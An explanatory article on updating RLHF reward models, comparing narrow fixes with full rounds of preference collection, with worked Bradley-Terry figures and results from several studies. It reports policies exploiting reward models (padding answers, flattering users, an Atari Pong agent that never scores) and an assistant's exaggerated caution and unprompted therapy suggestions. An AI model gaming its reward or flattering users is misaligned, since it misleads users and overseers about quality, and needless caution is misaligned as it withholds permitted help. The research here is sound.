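# Updating a reward model during RLHF: narrow fixes and full rounds of preference collection

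## Reward models, preference data and the two ways of updating them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to judge every answer produced during training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran a million training episodes using about 65,000 human comparisons.

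As this training changes the language model, it eventually writes answers unlike any in the fixed set of comparisons, but the reward model still has to score them. Developers can respond with a narrow fix or a full round. In a narrow fix, they use a small set of preferences, or a small change to the reward, to correct one known fault. In a full round, they collect a broad set of human comparisons of current answers, then retrain the reward model and the language model.

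Suppose an assistant has begun to flatter its users. When someone pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send, the assistant calls it outstanding, although an earlier version would have pointed out that the letter names the wrong company. This behavior is usually called sycophancy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it among the biases that enter unintentionally through preference data.

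### One cycle of RLHF

The cycle starts from a model that can already answer passably, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on answers written by people. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", meaning a distribution over the answers it could give to a prompt.

Developers sample two answers from the policy and show them to a labeller. For the cover letter, answer A points out the wrong company name and answer B praises the tone. The labeller picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair. Such labels are noisy. In the data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and the researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that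 ran the project.

The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores and σ is the logistic function. If the frank answer scores 1.5 and the flattering one 0.5, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks the frank answer is 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made the method popular, compares this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so developers fix the zero by convention.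 Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

If the labeller picks the frank answer, as predicted, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks the flattering one, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the reward model gave to the label it received, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one. Narrow fixes depend on this difference, because it means that pairs that contradict a reward model change it much more than pairs that agree with it.

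Next comes the policy. Developers freeze the reward model, let the policy write answers to a large stock of prompts, and use a reinforcement-learning algorithm to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The usual choice has been PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far any single update can go. They also subtract a penalty from the score:

R = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

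In this formula, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ its starting point. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The strength of the penalty, β, seems to be a matter of preference. They set it to 0.05, and their two final policies ended up 18 and 14 nats from the start, so the average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

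The penalty slows the policy down but does not correct the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the optimal policy under a penalised reward. In that policy, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reward model overrates flattery by 0.2 points, its predicted preference between two equally good answers shifts from 50% to 55% in favour of the flattering one, an error few test sets would reveal. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^4, or about 55. Actual training runs stop well short of the optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues measured in their own. Still, an assistant can learn to flatter heavily in this way even if its labellers only slightly preferred praise.

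### When the policy moves on

On-policy data are preference pairs whose answers come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. In reinforcement learning proper, the term covers only data from the newest version at each update, but Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use it more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Stale data are pairs whose answers come from policies that the current one has moved away from. Their labels can still be correct. For example, the person who preferred the frank comment on the cover letter to a mildly warm one is still right, but that pair contains nothing like the effusive praise that the assistant now produces.

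Coverage is how well the training pairs represent the answers that the reward model now has to score, and it shrinks as the policy shifts towards answers that score well. Overoptimisation is training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it by optimising policies to different degrees against one reward model and having labellers compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and with the heaviest, higher scores went with worse summaries.

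### From continuous feedback to rounds

In the earliest version of RLHF, the preference data had little time to become outdated because policy training, human comparison and reward fitting ran at the same time. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They also tried gathering every comparison at the start, using simulated labels. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the volleys went on without end. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the researchers concluded that feedback has to be collected throughout training.

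Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their system paused the policy's training whenever human labels fell behind schedule, and it retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit, over two million episodes. Whether this helped depended on the task. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 comparisons of the starting model's output did as well as 5,000 gathered during training, and as well as 20,000. For summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continuous collection on 64% of posts, according to the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%), though the human comparisons were noisy.

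The engineering was difficult because a bug in any one component stopped the whole system. Mistakes in labelling were also hard to contain, since the system had already trained the reward model on some of a careless labeller's work before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting comparisons of the new policy's outputs.

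Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries in rounds and trained each new reward model on everything collected so far. The pool grew from about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model to about 41,900 for the second and 47,100 for the third. They say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. As a result, more than half of the final pool compared only human-written summaries and the output of their first two supervised models. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, also relied mostly on comparisons from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, although Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that collection and training can alternate indefinitely.

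For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, which they updated roughly weekly, and gathered 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness. In each iteration they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models, which they call "preference models", and trained new policies against those. Because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

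Bai and colleagues called this "iterated online RLHF". "Online" conventionally means that one model keeps learning as data arrive, as the policy did in Ziegler and colleagues' system. Bai and colleagues point out that their usage differs, because they train a new model at each iteration on a data set that now includes fresh comparisons. Their procedure is therefore a series of full rounds. *RLHF Deciphered*, a survey by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), treats "iterated" and "online" RLHF as two names for one procedure, so the label alone does not show which sense of "online" a paper uses.

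### The two updates side by side

| | Narrow fix | Full round |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A small set of preferences about one fault, or a small change to the reward | Thousands of new comparisons of current answers, over many kinds of prompt |
| Retrains | The reward model, unless the change is to the reward alone; then the policy | A reward model on old and new data together, then the policy |
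| Takes | Probably days, plus the policy's training | About a week with labellers already at work, about six weeks for a typical bought-in collection |
| Can change | How the reward treats a fault that somebody has noticed | Scores across whatever the policy now writes, including faults that nobody has named |

For the flattering assistant, a narrow fix might be to train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ in little except that one is frank and the other flattering, with the frank one labelled as better. Alternatively, the developers could leave the reward model unchanged and subtract something from the reward of any answer that opens with praise. Either way, they then have to train the policy again, because users interact with the policy and not the reward model. The results of Ziegler and colleagues on style give some reason to expect that a few thousand labels can be enough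 when the quality is easy to recognise. If the assistant has also started inventing references, the pairs about praise contain no information on that, so the reward model will score invented references as it did before.

A full round could catch both faults, because labellers compare the assistant's current answers, but it could also make the flattery worse. Lambert traces sycophancy to the labellers, whose written instructions often don't address their liking for flattery. If they prefer answers that praise them, thirty thousand new comparisons will make the reward model match that preference more closely. One precaution under discussion is to have someone other than a prompt's author judge the answers to it, on the assumption that people are poor judges of compliments to themselves. This is awkward in conversations of several turns, which would have to pause while a second person judged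 the answers.

A full round of preference collection takes much more money and time than a narrow fix, although figures are available only for the full round. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly batches, and a small contract costs about $500,000. The early weeks go largely on calibration, and teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours, and then about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy. The weekly cycle used by Bai and colleagues depended on having crowdworkers and an interface already in place. A narrow fix avoids most of the contracting and calibration. The table's estimate that it takes days is inferred from this, without published timings to support it. Current practice at the large companies may well be different. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has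 released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They made a small adjustment, similar to a narrow fix, by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in the policy's training while leaving the preference data unchanged. This partly solved the problem. The rest of it came from how they had collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two answers at each turn, so the data held no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request beyond the opening exchange. The researchers planned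 a new round of preference collection to address this, in which people would choose the best answer.

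## How old preference data loses coverage

Human labels constrain a reward model's scores on the kinds of answers that earlier policies wrote. Once training leads the policy to write other kinds, the reward model scores them by extrapolating from patterns that fit the old answers. A developer can't tell from the score alone whether it is an extrapolation or is supported by thousands of labels.

### A toy case

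Suppose answers differ only in padding, and let p be the number of sentences an answer contains beyond what the question needs. Readers like a little extra context but dislike a lot of it, so the true reward is p up to two extra sentences and 4 − p after that. The early policy adds between zero and two sentences, and labellers compare those answers. A linear reward model trained on their choices learns "score = p", which equals the true reward over that range.

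| Extra sentences (p) | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 |

During training, the policy pads its answers more because longer answers score higher, and it continues past two extra sentences. Beyond that point, each extra sentence adds a point to the score and takes a point off the true reward, so every update that raises the score makes the answers worse. At p = 5, the score is 5 and the true reward is −1. By the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer five extra sentences to two 95% of the time, but they would actually do so 5% of the time.

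Testing on held-out pairs from the early policy would not expose the error, because the line fits those pairs as well as any model could. Training two reward models on separate halves of the old data and checking whether they agree would not expose it either, because both would learn the same line.

Length causes this problem in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain out-of-distribution failure with almost the same example, and mention that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

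### Why more old data may not help

Labeling more pairs would not help in the toy case, where a million more comparisons between zero and two sentences would leave the line where it is. But real language models give every possible answer some probability, so a large enough collection from the early policy would include a few badly padded answers, and one might hope that these would correct the reward model.

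Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this hope can fail even with unlimited data. They treat the problem as covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. People's tastes hold still and the answers move. Write π₁ for the starting policy, πᵢ for the policy after some training, and Lᵢ for the reward model's average loss on pairs from πᵢ. With unlimited pairs from π₁, training finds the parameters θ° that give the lowest average loss on π₁'s answers. The policy now needs the parameters θ* that give the lowest loss on πᵢ's answers. By the definition of θ*,

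Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first policy update, when πᵢ is still π₁.

The argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If some setting did, it would be best on both sets of answers and the gap would close. A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, and training puts the errors where the old answers were rare.

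In the padding case, suppose 99 of every 100 old pairs compare no padding with two extra sentences, and the other compares two extra sentences with five. If the labels follow the true rewards through the Bradley-Terry rule, the best linear model has a slope of about 0.94. Without the rare pairs the slope would be 1, so they barely affect it. Collecting more pairs in the same proportions doesn't change this slope. If the new policy's pairs all compare two extra sentences with five, the best linear model for them has a slope of −1 and an average loss of 0.19, while the old slope gives a loss of about 2.74.

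If the reward model is wrong about the policy's current answers, the direction in which it pushes the policy is generally wrong too. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training. They illustrate this with a policy that picks points on a plane, a bumpy true reward, and a reward model with a single hidden layer of four units. As the policy moved, they checked how often the reward model and the true reward ranked pairs of its current points the same way. Agreement was high at the start and fell quickly, and the true reward improved for a while before getting worse. (Their remedy, which gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likeliest to write, needs no new labels and comes up again later.)

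It is debatable how much of this applies to large reward models. A network with four hidden units is misspecified by design, but one with 70 billion parameters can represent far more complicated preferences, and to that extent the argument about unlimited data is weaker. Flexible models have a different problem when data are finite. If the linear model is given a bend at p = 2, with the size of the bend as an extra parameter, it can represent the true reward. But comparisons between zero and two sentences of padding contain no information about the bend, so the fitted score at p = 5 could be almost anything, depending on how training started. In both cases, the developer needs labels on heavily padded answers.

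### How far a policy can move

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used the scores of a larger, 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against these models, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

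They tried two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers from it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

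The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero when d is e times that value, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

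Gao and colleagues expected that the eventual fall in true reward, and most of β, came from answers outside the reward model's training distribution, though they did not test this directly. Suppose instead that the reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise. Picking answers with high scores would then partly select for positive noise, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score, but under fairly mild conditions on the noise it would still rise. Noise can therefore explain a low α but not the fall. In their reinforcement-learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, which is roughly what one would expect if small models are more badly misspecified.

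In these experiments, the KL penalty helped less than its usual justification suggests. It made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given distance from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula for overoptimization to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, the formula fitted about twice as closely as a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Overoptimization therefore also occurs without a separate reward model.

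The role of the amount of data took longer to work out. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that more data helped after that. Four passes over one data set gained nothing over a single pass, whereas four times as many comparisons gained a good deal. They found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

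√min(log M, K)

If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so no method can use them to find anything better than the best of those. Similarly, a policy that may move only K nats can gain at most about as much as picking the best of e^K answers. The lower of these two limits applies, so a policy that stops short of log M nats misses some of the available improvement, while going well beyond that risks overoptimisation. On this account, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies moving the policy only about 2.3 nats further.

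Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and growth proportional to M explained only 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very fast.

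All the comparisons in this experiment used answers from one fixed policy, so the curve shows how much a developer gains from buying more old data. At 300,000 comparisons, extra data still helped, but too little to justify its cost. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels, because each increase in M also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Both optimisation methods in the test only chose among, or reweighted, answers that the fixed policy had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels, actual policy training and comparisons chosen during training to future work.

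### Reward models at Meta, month by month

Fewer results come from working products. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a chat model that Meta built to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in *CharacterFlywheel*. Over the autumn of 2024, they trained a series of reward models, each on all the preference pairs available at the time, and measured how often each agreed with the labels in four dated batches.

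For the static data, annotators read a recorded conversation and judged the final answers. For the interactive data, they chatted with the character themselves and judged the answers turn by turn. Each cell below gives accuracy on the static data, then on the interactive data. Random guessing would score 0.5. Italics mark batches newer than anything in the reward model's training data.

| Latest training data | 23 Sept batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
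|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 / 0.608 | *0.572 / 0.503* | *0.558 / 0.500* | *0.575 / 0.513* |
| 18 October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | *0.557 / 0.510* | *0.555 / 0.521* |
| 18 November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | *0.619 / 0.546* |
| 29 December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

The September reward model's accuracy drops by 15 points on static data collected less than four weeks later, and on later interactive data it is no better than chance. The 15-point drop may overstate how quickly preference data go stale, because Nie and colleagues do not say whether they kept each batch's test pairs out of the training data for models that learned from that batch. If they did not, the model's score of 0.725 on its own batch partly reflects memorization, and the real drop is smaller.

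Some comparisons avoid the problem because none of the models had trained on the batch being scored. On the November batch, the September and October models score 0.558 and 0.557, so the extra month of data didn't help. On the December batch, the November model scores 0.619, against 0.575 and 0.555 for the two older models, so fresher data raised the score by 0.044 to 0.064. The September model also does no worse on the December batch than on the October one, although the policy had more than two further months to change. If the policy had drifted steadily away from the old answers, the September model's score would have kept falling.

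Much besides the policy changed between batches. Meta released new versions of the chat model about once a month and refreshed the conversations it drew from user traffic. The characters had just begun to generate images, first on request and then unprompted. Nie and colleagues revised the annotators' questions as new features and faults appeared, although they say they kept the guidelines as constant as they could. Many of the answers came from a pool of models, or from prompts that experts had written for improving a reply, rather than from the newest policy.

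Noisy labels can also hide a real change in a reward model when the test set has only one label per pair. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. A pointwise reward model scored about 59% against one randomly chosen annotator's label before training on the new pairs, and between 59% and 60% afterwards. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%.

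The old labels seem to have stayed valid. Adding later batches to the training data barely changed accuracy on the September batch, which went from 0.725 to 0.742 on static data. If people's preferences had reversed, the old and new pairs would have trained the reward model toward opposite preferences, and accuracy on the older batches should have fallen.

### New answers, new prompts and harder pairs

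The reward model's accuracy can fall from one batch to the next because the policy writes new kinds of answers, users send new prompts, or the two answers in a pair have become harder to tell apart. Meta's batches mix all three causes, but other experiments come closer to isolating them.

For new kinds of answer, the clearest evidence comes from simulations, in which the task and the source of the labels stay fixed while the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' curves and Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment both come from such simulations. In the Pong experiment, the agent never tried to score when the researchers gathered every comparison at the start. The game never changed and the labels were simulated, so neither new prompts nor tired labellers can explain the result. A beginner at Pong loses points constantly and seldom wins one, so the early clips probably gave the reward model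 plenty of examples of what to avoid and very few of what to aim for.

Prompts can become outdated separately. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. They then gave each copy to a different group of users. Recent prompts raised engagement depth, the amount of activity among people who used the product at all, by 10.6%. They raised engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used it, by 1.6%.

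A prompt in this system is the first part of a real conversation, and the policy writes only the next reply. Older prompts therefore contain both older user requests and replies by older models, and either could have caused the difference. The experiment tested stale prompts but did not compare old preference labels with new ones, so it gives no estimate of the effect of stale labels. It also measured engagement, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with answer quality.

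Harder pairs can lower accuracy without any fault in the reward model. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from their initial models, then from models using rejection sampling (also called best-of-n), and finally from policies that they updated weekly. Accuracy on the three test sets was 74%, 70% and 67%, respectively. New kinds of answer may explain some of the decline, but the weekly policies also added many high-quality answers, and it is harder for labellers to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one.

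Under the Bradley-Terry model, pairs need to become only slightly harder for a reward model's accuracy to fall by seven points. If every pair had the same true difference in score, labellers would pick the better answer 74% of the time when that difference was 1.05 and 67% of the time when it was 0.71. Even a reward model that gave every answer its true score would show the same fall in accuracy. At Meta, harder pairs are unlikely to be the main explanation, since the December reward model reached about 0.74 on the static data of every batch, although this again assumes that the test pairs were new to it. Having several people label the same pairs would help to show whether the pairs or the reward model caused a fall. If the labellers agree with one another as often as before but the reward model agrees with them less, the pairs have not become harder and the reward model is worse at judging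 them.

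## Making a narrow fix to a reward model

A narrow fix begins when someone notices a fault and can describe it. The developer defines the fault as a measurable difference between two answers, builds preference pairs that differ in that way, and mixes them with older pairs. After training the reward model on the mixture, the developer tests it on the fault and on everything else, then trains the policy against it.

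### Stating the fault as a difference between two answers

"The assistant flatters people" is too vague to test. A testable version takes an answer about the cover letter, adds one flattering sentence and records how much the score rises. Suppose the rise averages 0.8 over a few hundred such pairs. By the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model then predicts that labellers will prefer the flattering answer, at equal quality, with probability

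1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 69%

A premium of this size can also outweigh a real difference in quality. If the frank answer should score 0.5 higher, labellers should pick the flattering one 38% of the time, but the reward model predicts 57%.

It is hard to make two answers that differ only in flattery, because a language model asked to add praise tends to change other wording as well. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o add a feature to an answer and then remove it from the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. They built 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote served as the human preference.

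Some faults would have gone unnoticed without the human votes. On average, four open reward models scored the jargon-heavy answer higher in 47.5% of pairs, which looks like no preference, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time. The developer therefore has to decide whether praise should lower an answer's score or have no effect on it, because people enjoy praise and their votes won't settle the question.

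The old data sometimes show where a fault came from. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from these reward models' training data, when only one answer contained a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. At Meta, Nie and colleagues routinely compare length, formatting, emoji use and stock phrases between preferred and rejected answers. They also drop new pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model is less likely to learn those features as shortcuts.

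### How much weight the new pairs carry

Suppose the developer has 100,000 old pairs and adds 1,000 new ones, each with the frank answer labelled as better. The new pairs make up just under 1% of the data. Giving each new pair a weight of 10 in the loss, or repeating it ten times in the data, raises their share to 9.1%. A weight of 100 would raise it to half.

These shares understate the effect, because most old pairs contain no information about flattery. Suppose that 5,000 of them set a flattering answer against a frank one of equal quality, and that labellers chose the flattering one in 3,450, or 69%. If the reward model gives flattery the same premium b on every prompt, and each new pair has weight w, the best-fitting premium is

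b = log [3,450 / (1,550 + 1,000w)]

| Weight on each new pair | Share of all training data | Fitted premium for flattery | Predicted preference for flattery at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.80 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0% | +0.30 | 58% |
| 2 | 2.0% | −0.03 | 49% |
| 4 | 3.8% | −0.48 | 38% |
| 10 | 9.1% | −1.21 | 23% |

In this example, a weight of about 2 removes the premium. At a weight of 10, the reward model penalises flattery more heavily than it used to reward it. Only the old pairs stop the premium from falling further. Every new pair has the same label, so training on the new pairs alone would keep lowering the premium until training stopped.

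In practice, developers seldom know how many old pairs relate to the fault, so it makes sense to try several weights and measure the result. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this in a system where people correct some of an AI labeller's judgements. Using each human-labelled pair once or eight times produced worse reward models than using weights in between. Too little repetition did more harm early on, when there were few human labels, and too much did more harm later. They attributed the later harm to overfitting, and recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it as labels accumulate.

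### Retraining or continuing, and then testing

The developer can retrain the reward model from the start on old and new pairs together, or continue training the existing model, which takes much less compute. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) compared these options on a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 75,000 old pairs and about 5% more that they had generated automatically. The original reward model ranked 68.75% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Retraining from the start on all the pairs gave 67.01%. Continuing on the new pairs alone gave 51.51%, hardly better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%.

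Those runs left out the old pairs, so they don't show that continued training always fails. Bharadwaj and colleagues also continued training finished reward models, using 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature, and average scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, hardly moved. Both teams used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. Bharadwaj and colleagues used matrices of rank 16, compared with 1,024 for Pathmanathan and Huang, so their training could change the model much less. Pathmanathan and Huang had also selected pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly, which change a reward model most. Mixing old pairs into continued training seems a sensible precaution, though neither team isolated its effect.

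To test the fix, the developer needs prompts that were not in the training pairs, ideally with the flattery worded differently. A measured preference of 69% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 test pairs and about three with 1,000. A fix that lowers the preference to 55% looks successful but leaves a premium of 0.2, which can still produce heavy flattery, as calculated earlier. It therefore helps to record the average score difference as well as which answer wins.

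To check the reward model outside the area of the fix, the developer can rerun it on the old held-out pairs, with results broken down by type of prompt, and on a public benchmark such as RewardBench. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that RewardBench is only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will be in practice.

### Pairs made by rewriting answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their training pairs from the about 80,000 pairs their reward models had already been trained on. They picked pairs in which neither answer showed the fault and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. Each new pair contains the originally preferred answer and a rejected answer that is now also flattering, vague, or full of jargon. This method, counterfactual data augmentation, needs no new human labels, because adding a fault to the worse answer should not make it the better one.

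The training pairs are thus less strict than the test pairs, since the two answers differ in general quality as well as in the fault. If the preferred answer originally scored 1.0 higher and flattery adds 0.8 to the other answer's score, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, with a predicted probability of 55%. The slope of the loss is then 0.45, against 0.69 for a pair that differs only in flattery. Training can also reduce the loss by widening the score gap for general quality without changing how much flattery adds. The reward model would probably learn more from stricter pairs, but someone would have to decide that the frank answer in each is better.

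The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the reward model prefers the answer with more of the feature | How often it disagrees with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
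| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. It also reduced the reward models' bias toward longer responses, but the data are not enough to tell whether this brought the models closer to people's judgements. Averaged over the five features, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

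For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though the interval is wide. These reward models had already preferred the sycophantic answer less often than people did, and the new pairs reduced that preference further. A developer who wants to reproduce people's choices would call this overcorrection, but one who has decided that flattery is bad for users might be content if the 7.9-point fall is real.

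Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried fixing the preferences for length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. The preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human 33.7%. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. On these figures, a developer may be able to correct several known faults in a reward model in one training run.

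All the questions were single-turn and in English. Sycophancy may look different in a long conversation, where the user can repeat an opinion and the assistant can gradually give way.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

Rewriting works only for faults that somebody has already identified. Pathmanathan and Huang look for other faults with REFORM, a method for generating answers that the reward model scores wrongly. They start with a policy trained to write good answers, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, they choose from its five most likely tokens the one that most lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. This should produce a good answer with a low score. They also do the reverse, using a policy trained on flipped preferences and choosing tokens that raise the score, to produce bad answers with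 high scores.

They ran this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because their earlier work had suggested that such pairs most influence what a reward model learns. They kept the generated answers that reversed the reward model's ranking, put each into a new pair with the ranking corrected, and retrained the model.

The experiments used two data sets about safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (75,077 pairs). To test the retrained reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang altered answers by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these alterations than the original ones, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. These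 drops could be due to chance, since there were only 512 test pairs from each data set.

Nobody checked the labels on the new pairs. An answer counts as good because a well-trained policy wrote it, and one published example shows the risk. The original reward model gave −1.21 to a badly spelled refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank and 2.08 to an answer that did help, so the refusal went into the collection of wrongly scored answers. But the preferred answer in the original data also described how such an attack might work, and it scored 3.28. The scores on that prompt matched the training labels, so perhaps the labels needed correcting. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could send the generated answers to human labellers, which would catch cases like this.

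A person also has to work out what the answers found by the search have in common. If the search turned up flattering answers with high scores, someone would have to notice the flattery before anyone could build a proper test for it.

### Human labels where the AI labeller is probably wrong

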